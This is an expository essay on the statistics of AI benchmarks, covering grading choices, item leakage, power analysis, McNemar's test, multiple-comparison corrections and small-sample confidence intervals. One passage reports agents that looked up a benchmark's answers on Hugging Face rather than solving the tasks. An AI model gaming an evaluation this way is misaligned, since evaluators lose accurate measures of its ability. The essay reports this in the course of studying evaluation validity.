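A program can only grade what its author can specify in advance. In contract law, Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish between finding the important clauses in a contract and advising a client on the risks, and their benchmark, CUAD, tests only the first. The model marks a passage, and a program compares it with the passage the annotators marked. The program divides the number of words the two passages share by the number of words that appear in either, and counts a match if the result is at least 0.5. Advice on risk depends on the client's industry, priorities and appetite for risk, so there is no single passage to compare it with.

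METR accepts a similar restriction. All the tasks in its original time-horizon study are scored automatically. In a passage quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, METR acknowledges that this tends to make the tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for "sensible value judgments". Very few of the tasks penalize a single mistake, also partly because human baselines for such tasks would be more expensive to collect.

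These restrictions affect the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, in later work, agents did substantially worse when graders judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it. Kwa and colleagues also rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But scores improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks. So an automatically graded benchmark may track progress reasonably well while overstating how much of the real job a model can do.

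In PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version of PaperBench, the agent writes the code for replicating a paper, but the benchmark never runs it. This halves the cost of running the agent to about $4,000 and cuts grading from $66 to $10 per paper. But a good score no longer shows that the replication works, so a paper using Code-Dev should claim only that the agent writes suitable code.

Human grading avoids these restrictions, but it is hard for others to repeat. In the contract-law example, a sceptical outsider would need $31,500 to redo one round, and new lawyers might disagree with the original ones. A model judge costs less than a lawyer, though its grades need checking against human ones. If the original team publishes every answer with its grade, an outsider could pay a lawyer $1,000 to regrade 100 randomly chosen answers out of the 3,000, without running any models. That would reveal a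 careless or biased grader, but not whether the models would give the same answers again.

Hugging Face argues for publishing results on individual items. Laboratories, academics and auditors often pay to run the same models on the same benchmarks because earlier teams released only a final percentage. If those teams shared their item results, others could spend that money on repeat runs or new items.

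### Public, private and refreshed items

Outsiders can rerun a benchmark cheaply only if its items are public, but public items can become less useful for measuring ability. A developer may include the questions and answers in a model's training data, even by accident, and the model can then score well from memory. Agents with web access can also look up answers during the test. When Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search their agents' logs, they found agents looking for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, instead of solving the task. They also found that one agent program for an airline customer-service benchmark contained leaked test data, so the results they had paid for were invalid.

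Keeping items private reduces this risk, but the benchmark's makers must then pay to run the tests. Outsiders can't rerun the test and have to trust the makers' grading. The items also aren't fully private, because testing a model through its developer's online service sends the questions to that developer.

A mixed design publishes some items and keeps the rest private. If the contract-law team published 100 items and kept 200 private, outsiders could check the grading on the public ones, and the private ones would give a score less affected by leaks. At 70% correct, the 95% interval for the private score would be ±6.4 points, compared with ±5.2 for all 300. Hugging Face cites a review of 17 agent benchmarks in which seven had no held-out set and another five had one that did not test the right kind of generalisation.

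The remaining option is to replace items regularly, as LiveBench does, which makes building them a recurring cost. Replacing all 300 contract-law items costs $30,000 each time, and replacing a third costs $10,000. A team with $30,000 for three years of building can afford only 100 items at a time if it expects to replace the whole set every year.

New items also break comparisons with old scores. If the new items are harder, a model tested this year looks worse than an equally capable one tested last year, so the team has to rerun the older models. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models after revising its tasks, partly because some were no longer available. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Most of the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals. METR attributes the changes mainly to chance and to the new tasks,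 which it thinks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

To keep that mix stable, a team needs precise instructions for writing new items, especially if someone else will write them. Raff and colleagues cite an attempt to replicate studies that predicted patient deaths, where the published descriptions were too vague to collect comparable new data. A benchmark that publishes its items without its writing and labelling rules has the same problem once those items leak.

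Unsolved problems avoid the cost of a reference answer where a program can check the solution, but each one may be useful only until someone publishes a solution. A comment on the METR staff member's essay suggests testing several models on a new batch of problems on the day of release. This makes the comparison between those models fair, but comparing them with a model that comes out six months later means testing all of them on another new batch.

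## Calculating how many items a comparison needs

A new batch of items is worth paying for only if it is large enough to reveal the differences people care about. Benchmark designers can calculate the necessary size before writing any items, using a method called power analysis. They choose the smallest difference that matters and the error rates they will accept, estimate how much the difference between two models' scores varies from item to item, and solve for N, the number of items. Readers of a published result can instead start from N and solve for the smallest difference the test was likely to detect.

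### Choosing the inputs

The size of the difference to be detected has the largest effect on the number of items needed, because halving the difference quadruples that number. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends planning for the smallest change that would alter a decision, rather than the improvement the researchers hope to report. Suppose a company will switch to a cheaper model unless that model is at least 5 points worse. The company should plan to detect a 5-point difference, because detecting a 1-point difference wouldn't change its decision.

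When the outcome being counted is rare, an important difference can be very small in percentage points. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of dangerous requests, halving that rate is a large improvement but a change of only half a percentage point. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that detecting it would take about 3,679 prompts per model with a test for improvement only, and 4,670 with a test for change in either direction. HarmBench, a widely cited set of 400 such prompts, would detect the improvement only 19% of the time.

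The planner also sets the false-alarm rate and the power. The false-alarm rate is the chance of reporting a difference between models that are equally good, and by convention it is 5%. Power is the chance of detecting the chosen difference if it exists, and the usual target is 80%. Raising power to 90% takes about a third more items.

The last input is the variance, across items, of the difference between the two models' scores. If the grader scores each answer 0 or 1, the difference on an item is +1, 0 or −1. The variance is larger when the two scores differ more often, so a pilot mainly has to measure how often they differ.

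Earlier results on similar items can serve as the pilot. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, looked at 144 models submitted to SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test with separate development and test sets. Both the gap between two models and their rate of agreement were almost the same on the two sets, with correlations of 0.99. They used the development results to find 19 submissions that should have had at least an 80% chance of significantly beating the previous best model, and 14 of them (74%) did so on the test set. The method works less well if developers have tuned a model heavily on the development items, because its lead there will be inflated.

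A very small pilot gives a poor estimate of how often two models disagree, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises adding a margin to the result. If the models disagree on a third of 50 pilot items, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 20% to 46%. The number of items needed is roughly proportional to that rate, so the top of the interval requires more than twice as many items as the bottom.

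### Deriving the formula

Suppose the true difference is δ and the item-by-item differences have variance V. With N items, the standard error of the measured difference is √(V/N). At a 5% false-alarm rate, the analyst reports a difference when the measured difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

If the true difference is δ, measured differences scatter around δ in a bell curve. We want 80% of them to land beyond the cut-off, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. So δ has to be 0.84 standard errors above the cut-off, or 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors above zero:

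δ = 2.80 × √( V / N )

Solving for N, with the unrounded values, gives:

N = 7.85 × V / δ²

Miller writes the same formula with the variance split into its sources:

N = (z₁ + z₂)² × ( ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B ) / δ²

Here z₁ and z₂ are the 1.96 and 0.84 from above. The term ω² is the data noise, which is the variance across items of the difference between the two models' chances of success. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² are each model's prediction noise, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers each model gives per item.

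In Miller's example, the score on each item is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, so there is no prediction noise. Miller sets ω² to 1/9, so detecting a 3-point difference requires 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03² = 969 items. Miller therefore recommends that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions.

That recommendation depends heavily on the assumed variance. Miller describes scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives each model's scores a variance of 1/12, and a correlation of 0.5 between the models. The variance of the difference should then be 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/12, which requires 727 items. The figure of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third.

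Prediction noise changes the requirement much more. Most benchmarks record one right or wrong answer per item instead of a probability. Miller's value for the prediction noise in that case is 1/6 per model, which raises the total variance from 1/9 to 4/9 and the number of items needed from 969 to 3,876. Having each model answer each item several times would bring that number back down.

### Pairing and McNemar's test

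For right-or-wrong scores, the variance of the difference follows from the two accuracies and the correlation ρ between the models' item scores:

V = p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) − 2ρ √( p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B) )

The last term is the reduction in variance from pairing. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, works through a case where one model gets 65% right, the other gets 60%, and the correlation is 0.30. Subtracting the last term, 0.140, from the sum of the two separate variances, 0.2275 and 0.24, gives a V of 0.327. Detecting the 5-point gap therefore takes 7.85 × 0.327 / 0.05² ≈ 1,028 items.

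If each model had its own set of items, the last term would disappear and each set would need 1,468 items, or 2,936 in total. Giving both models the same items cuts the annotation work by almost two thirds, even at this modest correlation.

After the test, the usual way to check a paired result is McNemar's test, which the psychologist and statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the items where the models disagree. Let b be the number that only model A gets right and c the number that only model B gets right. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss between them, so b − c should be near zero with a variance of b + c. The test statistic is:

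(b − c)² / (b + c)

A statistic above 3.84, the square of 1.96, is significant at the 5% level. In Kotawala's case, the models disagree on about 33% of items, with 19% favoring the better model and 14% the other. On 1,028 items, that would typically mean 195 against 144, which gives a statistic of 7.7. On 100 items, it would mean 19 against 14 and a statistic of 0.8, far from significant.

With few disagreements, analysts should calculate the exact coin-toss probability instead. If the models are equally good, the probability that five disagreements all favour the same model is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6%, and for six disagreements it is 3%. A benchmark of any size therefore needs at least six disagreements for this test to find a significant difference at the 5% level.

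Pairing helps most when the models are very similar. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use a one-sided exact version of the test to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. A compressed model typically gives a different result from its original on about 10% of items. At 50% accuracy, that makes the variance of the difference a fifth of what it would be if the two models were tested on separate items. Combining several benchmarks, they found that a 0.79-point drop in one compressed model was strong evidence of damage (p = 0.00002).

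### What a benchmark of a given size can detect

The table below uses the variance of 0.327 from Kotawala's case. The third column gives the minimum detectable effect, which is the true gap that a benchmark detects 80% of the time. The last column gives the smallest measured gap that would be significant. The named benchmarks only illustrate the sizes, because each has its own variance.

| Items | A benchmark of about this size | Detectable true gap | Smallest significant measured gap |
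|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | AIME (both exams) | 29 points | 20.5 points |
| 100 | | 16 points | 11.2 points |
| 164 | HumanEval | 12.5 points | 8.8 points |
| 300 | FrontierMath | 9.3 points | 6.5 points |
| 500 | SWE-bench Verified | 7.2 points | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | | 5.1 points | 3.5 points |
| 12,032 | MMLU-Pro | 1.5 points | 1.0 point |

Someone who plans a benchmark around the last column will miss real differences half the time. With 500 items, about four tests in five will detect a true gap of 7.2 points between two models, but only about half will detect a true gap of 5 points. With 100 items, a true 5-point gap produces a significant result about one time in seven.

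The figure for 30 items is rough, since the bell-curve approximation is poor there and two models 29 points apart would not have accuracies of 65% and 60%. Kotawala tested the formula for larger sets on real data, drawing 1,000 random samples of the size given by the formula for each of three pairs of models with gaps of 6 to 10 points. McNemar's test found the difference in 80% to 83% of the samples.

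### A common mistake and a useful shortcut

Kotawala describes a mistake that halves the calculated number of items. The mistake is to plan a comparison of two models with a formula meant for comparing one model's score with a fixed value. When two models are tested, both scores have sampling error, so for 65% against 60% the calculation should start from about 1,471 items. Multiplying by 1 − ρ, here 0.70, to allow for pairing gives 1,030. The one-model formula starts from 736 items and gives 515 after the same adjustment. With 515 items, the chance of detecting the 5-point gap is about 51% instead of 80%.

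People often have no estimate of the correlation. They can then assume, based on the pattern Wang found, that V is about p(1 − p), where p is the models' accuracy. This is equivalent to assuming a correlation of 0.5.

Wang explains the pattern with a simple model of item difficulty. It assumes that each item has its own chance of being answered correctly, shared by two models of similar ability, and that these chances follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, a U-shaped curve in which most items are either easy or hard. Each model's score on an item then has a variance of p(1 − p). Half of this variance comes from differences in difficulty between items and half from the model's own randomness in answering. Subtracting one model's score from the other's cancels the difficulty component, so the variance of the difference is the sum of the two random halves, which is again p(1 − p).

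The evidence for the shortcut is fairly strong for right-or-wrong scores. Wang's model pairs mostly follow the predicted curve on tests that include SWE-bench Verified and MATH500. Kotawala's data also support it. Across 40 pairs, the unpaired calculation gave a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired one, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53.

The shortcut underestimates the variance on a multiple-choice test where models are close to guessing, because their answers are nearly independent and the variance is closer to 2p(1 − p). In Kotawala's worked case, where the correlation is only 0.30, the shortcut gives 736 items instead of 1,028. It greatly overestimates the variance for a model and its compressed version, which disagree on perhaps 10% of items. The shortcut is good enough for a first budget, but a planner who can run two models on even 100 or 200 existing items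 should use their disagreement rate.

### Leaderboards and many comparisons

For each pair of models on two public leaderboards, Kotawala used the formula to check whether the benchmark had enough items to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. Pairs for which it had too few items are "unresolved". This standard is stricter than statistical significance because it requires a gap of 2.80 standard errors instead of 1.96.

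The Open LLM Leaderboard data covered five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, which made 40 pairs. Of these, 11 were unresolved. They comprised all seven pairs with gaps of 2 points or less and four of the ten with gaps between 2 and 5 points. All 23 pairs with larger gaps were resolved. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, four of the nine pairs adjacent in rank were unresolved, even with 12,032 items.

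For such close pairs, the number of items needed depends heavily on how often the models agree. The models ranked seventh and eighth on MMLU-Pro were 0.91 points apart with a correlation of 0.90, and telling them apart takes about 4,600 items. The eighth and ninth were 0.86 points apart, almost the same gap, but their correlation was 0.75, and telling them apart would take about 13,100 items.

A gap between two models may be statistically significant even when the benchmark has too few items to detect a gap of that size reliably. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with 10,042 items, two models were 0.46 points apart. The approximate McNemar test gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact test gave 0.054, though the benchmark had only half the items needed to detect such a gap reliably. This item estimate is useful for designing the next benchmark, but it adds no evidence about these two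 models beyond the p-value. Card and colleagues warn that plugging an observed gap into a power formula only restates the p-value.

A leaderboard also makes many comparisons at once, which increases the chance of at least one false alarm. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. At least one of the six pairs of models looked significantly different in 19% of simulations. Six independent tests would have given 26%, but these tests overlap because each model appears in three of them.

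The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% false-alarm rate by the number of comparisons. In the simulation, it reduced the rate of at least one false alarm to 4%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and detects slightly more real differences. It applies the Bonferroni threshold to the smallest p-value and a slightly looser threshold to each successive p-value, stopping at the first that fails.

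Correcting for multiple comparisons can remove a large share of a benchmark's significant differences. Mandujano Reyes compared six older open models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, where their scores ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Of the 15 pairs of models, five differed significantly before correction and three after it. One of those three was so close to the threshold that it was not significant under a different but equally valid analysis.

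Large benchmarks have the same problem when the models' scores are close. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed nine models' scores on MMLU's 14,042 questions. After a Holm correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not significant, including the 0.8-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chandrahas could not pair the results by item because only the total scores were public. A paired analysis would probably have found more of the gaps significant.

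Planners should include the correction when they calculate the sample size. For 40 comparisons, the cut-off rises from 1.96 to 3.23 standard errors and the number of items rises by a factor of 2.11, so Kotawala's worked case would need about 2,170 items instead of 1,028. The correction also raises the number of unresolved leaderboard pairs from 11 to 14 of the 40. Comparing only the nine pairs of neighbours in a top ten requires about 1.7 times as many items as an uncorrected comparison. A paper that names one comparison in advance, such as a new method against the best existing one, needs no correction for pairs it makes no claim about.

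Checking the results repeatedly creates the same kind of problem. A researcher who keeps adding items until a gap becomes significant will eventually find one, even between equal models. Methods that allow continuous checking need more items, about 2.15 times as many in Kotawala's MMLU-Pro analysis. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) applies this idea to whole leaderboards. In one simulation, with the ranking checked after every item and the error limit set at 20%, its method wrongly rejected the true order in 18.4% of runs.

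Benchmark makers can spare readers these calculations by publishing them. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages with 322 test items, reports that its top five systems disagree on an average of 3.6% of items. At a strict false-alarm rate of 1%, it can reliably detect gaps among them of 3.6 points or more, but the largest gap between any two is 2.8 points. Each language has only about 26 items, so the benchmark does not rank systems by language.

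### Claiming that two models are equal

As with the two compressed models earlier, a claim of equality needs a margin m, set in advance, and evidence that the true gap is smaller than m. The standard method is to run two tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, one to rule out a gap above +m and the other to rule out a gap below −m. This is equivalent to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −m and +m.

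The number of items follows from similar reasoning. If the true gap is zero, the measured gap could stray too far in either direction. For an 80% chance of success, each direction can have only a 10% chance of failure, which corresponds to 1.28 standard errors. Each test's cut-off is 1.64 standard errors, so the formula is:

N = (1.64 + 1.28)² × V / m² ≈ 8.56 × V / m²

Certifying equality within a margin takes about 9% more items than detecting a gap of the same size. Singh uses 0.84 in place of 1.28, which allows a 20% chance of failure in each direction and so gives about 60% power instead of the intended 80%. Singh's estimate of 2,730 items for the two compressed models on GSM8K should therefore be about 3,780. The corrected formula also reverses Singh's claim that detecting a difference takes more items than certifying equality at the same margin.

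Singh's data on how often models disagree cover 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, mostly from a leaderboard of 2023 models. A typical pair disagreed on 14.0% of items on MMLU and 4.8% on GPQA, which is harder. At those rates, showing that two models score within 2 points of each other would take about 3,000 items on MMLU but about 1,040 on GPQA. Planners therefore can't tell how many items they need from how difficult a benchmark looks.

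In the same data, the share of items on which two models disagreed was typically about five times the difference between their scores. In 128 of the 145 comparisons with identical scores, the models got different items right. About 70% of the comparisons from the older leaderboard, and 78% of those from a newer set of models, had too few items to show either that the scores differed or that they were equal to within 2 points.

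All of these sizes assume a true gap of exactly zero. If one of Singh's two compressed models were 1 point better, the true gap would be only 1 point inside the margin, and the test would need about 10,900 items instead of 3,780. When compression probably does a little damage, it is more realistic to choose a wider margin or to report the gap with its interval without claiming equality.

### Small tests exaggerate what they find

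The main reason to doubt a significant result from a small test, which researchers sometimes treat as convincing, is that the test has low power. Card and colleagues illustrated this in 2020 with a new model that is truly 2 percentage points better than an old one, compared on a test of 500 items. The models disagree on 10% of items; the new model is right on 6% and the old one on 4%. The test has about 25% power, meaning it has about a one-in-four chance of detecting the difference.

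The measured gap has to be at least roughly 2.8 points to be significant on that test. A significant result that correctly favours the new model will therefore almost always overstate its lead. Card and colleagues calculate that significant results exaggerate the lead by a factor of 1.9 on average, so a reader would see an improvement of about 4 points when the true improvement is 2. With 2,000 items, power rises to nearly 80% and the exaggeration falls to a factor of 1.1.

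A very weak test can also favour the worse model. With 100 items, the variance in the table above and a true gap of 1 point, only about 5% of tests would be significant, and about three in ten of those would favour the worse model. Every significant result would show a gap of at least 11 points.

Card and colleagues found that many comparisons of the time were too small. GLUE was then a popular collection of language-understanding tests. For three of its tests, the average improvement that papers claimed was well below what the test could detect:

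| GLUE test | Items | Detectable gap | Average claimed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 points | 0.63 points |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 points | 0.57 points |

The larger GLUE tests had adequate statistical power. Card and colleagues estimated that 46% of all the improvements they examined came from comparisons with at least 80% power.

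They also examined 117 comparisons based on human ratings from a 2019 conference, 69% of which used 100 items or fewer. If authors publish mainly significant results, small studies should report larger improvements than big ones. The small studies did tend to report slightly larger improvements, but this could easily have been chance. Selecting results for significance necessarily exaggerates improvements, but this survey doesn't show how much that distorted the published record.

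These tests have long been too easy for current models, and today's agent benchmarks are often smaller than any of the three. When a benchmark of 100 items shows a significant gap, the true gap is probably smaller, especially if the developers tried several versions and reported the best.

### Fewer but harder items

Once several models solve some of the tasks in an agent benchmark, comparing them requires the ordinary statistics, as Wang points out for open problems. Agent benchmarks have few items, but their makers can argue that each success is worth more because the tasks are much more demanding than multiple-choice questions, and no model passes a long programming task by guessing. Removing lucky guesses does remove some noise.

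GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 open problems in FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of very hard items. A second model that solved the same two and three more would have more than double the score, but the models would differ on only three problems, too few for a significant difference. The second model would have to solve the same two and six more, for a total of eight. Its five proofs would still be impressive as mathematics, but they would be weak evidence that it is better at solving such problems.

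Wang considers why people trust small, hard tests of other people, such as a job interview with a few long problems. An interviewer watches how the candidate works, notices good ideas and mistakes, and can tell whether an answer came from memory. A typical benchmark, however, reduces hours of a model's work to a single pass or fail result. Wang concludes that if benchmarks keep getting smaller and harder, they will need to get more information from each item.

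*APEX-Accounting* (2026) suggests that this can work. It scores each of about 160 accounting tasks on several criteria instead of as a single pass or fail. Of the 36 pairs among nine models, 34 differed significantly after a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%, a looser standard than Bonferroni's. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 2 points for the gap between two close models, which is small enough to detect true gaps of 5 to 6 points with 80% power before correction. The table above gives about 13 points for pass-or-fail scores on 160 items. Some of the improvement probably comes from how similar these models are and how the benchmark combines repeated runs, rather than from partial credit.

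Researchers can also look at how a model reached a correct answer. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compares models using the records of their work on items they have solved. This seems most promising for agents, which can take very different routes through the same task, and less promising for science questions with short answers. The method also replaces an objective score with a judgement about quality, which needs its own validation.

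Harder items help when they replace items that every model passes. Suppose models A and B both pass the same 100 items of a 200-item benchmark and disagree on 40 of the other 100, with A passing 28 of those 40 and B passing 12. McNemar's statistic is 16² / 40 = 6.4, which is significant. Deleting the 100 items that both models pass doubles the gap from 8 points to 16, but the statistic is still 6.4. Kübler and colleagues prove in general that removing items on which two models agree leaves the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged. The 100 easy items cost money but added nothing to the comparison. Replacing them with items like the other 100 would roughly double the statistic.

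Items that do little to separate models can make up a large part of a benchmark. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that, on a 406-item test of Indian financial regulation, all twelve models tested passed 143 items and all failed another five. These 148 items, 36.5% of the total, could not separate any pair of models. A third of the items accounted for 69% of all the disagreements. *MMGist* (2026) examined 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks that combine images and text, and found that twelve models averaged above 90% on about half of them.

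Items that every model fails need closer inspection, because some are broken. In *MMGist*, no model solved 695 of the items, and a manual check found that 27.8% of these had a wrong reference answer, an ambiguous question or a similar defect. The rest may be worth keeping because they may separate future models, whereas an item that every current model passes is unlikely to become useful again.

Saturation therefore depends on which models someone wants to compare. In February 2026, Akhtar and colleagues gave a saturation index of 0.92 to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 0.22 to Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert questions. The best models on the exam were 11.4 points apart at the time. Newer models may have closed that gap, but an item that all of them solve can still distinguish smaller or cheaper models.

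Items on which models agree still matter for other claims. A model's own score depends on all the items, including the easy ones. Items that both models pass also affect claims of equality, because they shrink the gap between the two scores. If two models differ by 3 points on the hard half of a benchmark and both pass every item in the other half, they differ by only 1.5 points overall, which is within a 2-point margin for equality.

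## Error bars for a benchmark with tens of items

The usual confidence interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, assumes that sampling error follows a bell curve and estimates the curve's width from the measured score. With tens of items, both the assumption and the estimate can be badly wrong.

Suppose a benchmark has 20 items and a model gets all of them right. The standard error is √(1 × 0 / 20) = 0, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which would mean the model could never fail a similar item. If the model gets 18 right, the standard error is 6.7 points and the interval runs from 76.9% to 103.1%, which includes impossible scores. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 83.9% to 100% for 20 correct answers and from 69.9% to 97.2% for 18.

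Bowyer and colleagues found both problems in real results from a 20-question test by the software company LangChain and a 15-problem AIME exam from 2025. In the LangChain test, agents spell out words using 26 tools, one for each letter.

### Why the usual interval misses

An interval's coverage is how often it contains the true value, which should be 95% for a 95% interval. A model whose true accuracy is 90% gets a perfect score on 20 items with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The usual interval then shrinks to a single point at 100% and misses the true value. It also misses in the rare cases when the model gets 13 or fewer right. Its coverage is therefore 87.6%. The Wilson interval contains 90% whenever the model gets at least 16 right, so its coverage is 95.7%.

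Adding items doesn't steadily improve the interval's coverage. The number of right answers has to be a whole number, so a small change in the number of items or in the true accuracy can make the interval around a common score exclude the true accuracy. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that at a true accuracy of 50%, coverage is 95.1% with 17 items, 90.4% with 18 and 91.9% with 40. With 100 items, it is 95.2% at a true accuracy of 10.6% but 91.1% at 10.7%.

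Textbooks often allow the usual interval if the expected numbers of right and wrong answers are both at least 5 or 10. A benchmark with 40 items and 50% accuracy passes that check easily, with 20 of each, but the interval's coverage is still about 3 percentage points too low.

### Three better intervals

The **Wilson interval** contains every accuracy p for which the measured score lies within 1.96 standard errors of p. The difference from the usual method is that the standard error comes from p instead of from the measured score. For a perfect score on 20 items, the condition is:

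1 − p ≤ 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / 20 )

Squaring both sides and dividing by 1 − p gives 1 − p ≤ 0.192p, so p must be at least 1/1.192, or 83.9%. For a measured score s and z = 1.96, the general solution is:

( s + z²/2N ± z √( s(1 − s)/N + z²/4N² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/N )

The Wilson interval is centred on the score we would get after adding about four imaginary items, half of them right. A shortcut called the Agresti–Coull interval adds two right and two wrong answers and then applies the usual formula. For 18 out of 20, it gives 68.4% to 98.2%. For a perfect score, its upper limit is still above 100%, so the analyst has to cut it off there. Brown and colleagues recommend the Agresti–Coull interval for more than 40 items because it is simple, and the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for 40 or fewer.

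The **Clopper–Pearson interval** uses exact probabilities instead of a bell curve. If a model gets x of N items right, the limits solve:

- lower limit: P(x or more right, given p) = 2.5%
- upper limit: P(x or fewer right, given p) = 2.5%

When a model answers every item correctly, the upper limit is 100% and the lower limit for N items is 0.025^(1/N), which is 83.2% for 20 items. This method guarantees at least 95% coverage for every true accuracy, but its intervals are often wider than necessary, and Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative".

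The guarantee matters most for claims about rare failures. If a model's true accuracy is 99.2%, the Wilson interval from 20 items contains it only about 85% of the time. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) gives the Clopper–Pearson limit for another rare event, disagreement between two models. If they never disagree on N items, their true disagreement rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.025^(1/N), which is 17% for 20 items and 3.6% for 100.

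The **Beta–Bernoulli interval** is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which accuracies are plausible before the test. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, written Beta(1, 1), which treats all accuracies from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After x right answers out of N, the updated distribution is:

Beta( 1 + x, 1 + N − x )

The middle 95% of this distribution is a "credible interval". Given the prior, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying inside it. Many readers wrongly interpret confidence intervals this way. The method is most useful for estimating the probability that one model is better than another, or when answers can receive more than two grades. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) handles graded answers with a Dirichlet prior, which extends the Beta distribution to several categories, and tests the approach on small sets of competition mathematics problems.

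| Method | 18 of 20 right | 20 of 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| Usual interval | 76.9% to 103.1% | 100% to 100% |
| Bootstrap | 75% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 69.9% to 97.2% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 68.3% to 98.8% | 83.2% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 69.6% to 97.0% | 83.9% to 99.9% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 71.6% to 97.9% | 88.3% to 100% |

For a right-or-wrong score, the Wilson interval is a good default. In these examples, the limits from Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and the uniform prior differ by less than 2 points, while the usual interval puts the lower limit 7 to 16 points too high.

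### Simulated benchmarks with known answers

Bowyer and colleagues compared these methods on simulated benchmarks, where they knew the true accuracy. They drew 100 accuracies evenly from 0 to 1 and, for each one, generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). They counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. These rates were almost identical across five repeats of the experiment.

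With 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer items. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95% coverage at all four sizes.

Much of the shortfall comes from perfect and zero scores, for which the usual interval has zero width. If all accuracies are equally likely, so are all numbers of right answers from 0 to N, and the chance of a perfect or zero score is 2/(N + 1). That is 50% with 3 items, 18% with 10, 6% with 30 and 2% with 100. With 100 items, perfect and zero scores account for most of the gap between 92.5% and 95%.

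Bowyer and colleagues call the usual interval's performance "fairly catastrophic". That description is reasonable for 3 or 10 items but seems too strong for 100, at least for models with middling scores. For a model scoring near 100%, as is common on older benchmarks, the interval performs worse than it does on average.

The bootstrap did poorly too. It draws N results at random from the N observed ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. After thousands of such draws, the interval is the middle 95% of the recalculated scores. If a model got all 20 items right, every resample also scores 100%, so the interval again has zero width. For any set of right-or-wrong items, the resampled scores have the same standard error as the usual formula gives, so the bootstrap is unlikely to improve on that formula.

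Taking more bootstrap resamples doesn't make up for a small sample. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 per interval, but *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) explains that more resamples make the result less random and can't change its basic spread, which reflects the original sample. If the sample varies less than the population, the bootstrap interval will be too narrow.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, repairs the bootstrap by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data before resampling. For a perfect score on 20 items, this gives an interval of about 86% to 100%. In simulations with 10 to 250 items and true accuracies from 50% to 95%, the repaired bootstrap had coverage of about 95% or more throughout. With fewer than 50 items and high accuracy, the usual interval's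 coverage often fell below 90%, and sometimes to 60% or less.

The repair is most useful for scores, such as F1, that aren't simple averages and so have no Wilson formula. F1 combines the share of real cases that a model finds with the share of its reported cases that are real. When Anglin tested F1 on sets of 30 to 100 texts, 10% of them real cases, the ordinary bootstrap's coverage rarely reached even 90%.

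### What the prior does with 20 items

A Bayesian interval depends on its prior, and with only 20 items the choice of prior matters. The uniform prior carries about as much weight as two imaginary items, one right and one wrong. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), is also common. It carries half as much weight and puts more probability near 0% and 100%. Changing from the uniform prior to Jeffreys raises the lower limit by 2 points for a score of 18 out of 20, and by 4.4 points, to 88.3%, for a perfect score.

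The Jeffreys interval gives that higher limit, but Brown and colleagues show that its coverage drops sharply for some true accuracies very close to 0% or 100%. To fix this, they replace its lower limit for a perfect score with the Clopper–Pearson limit, which is 83.2% for 20 items.

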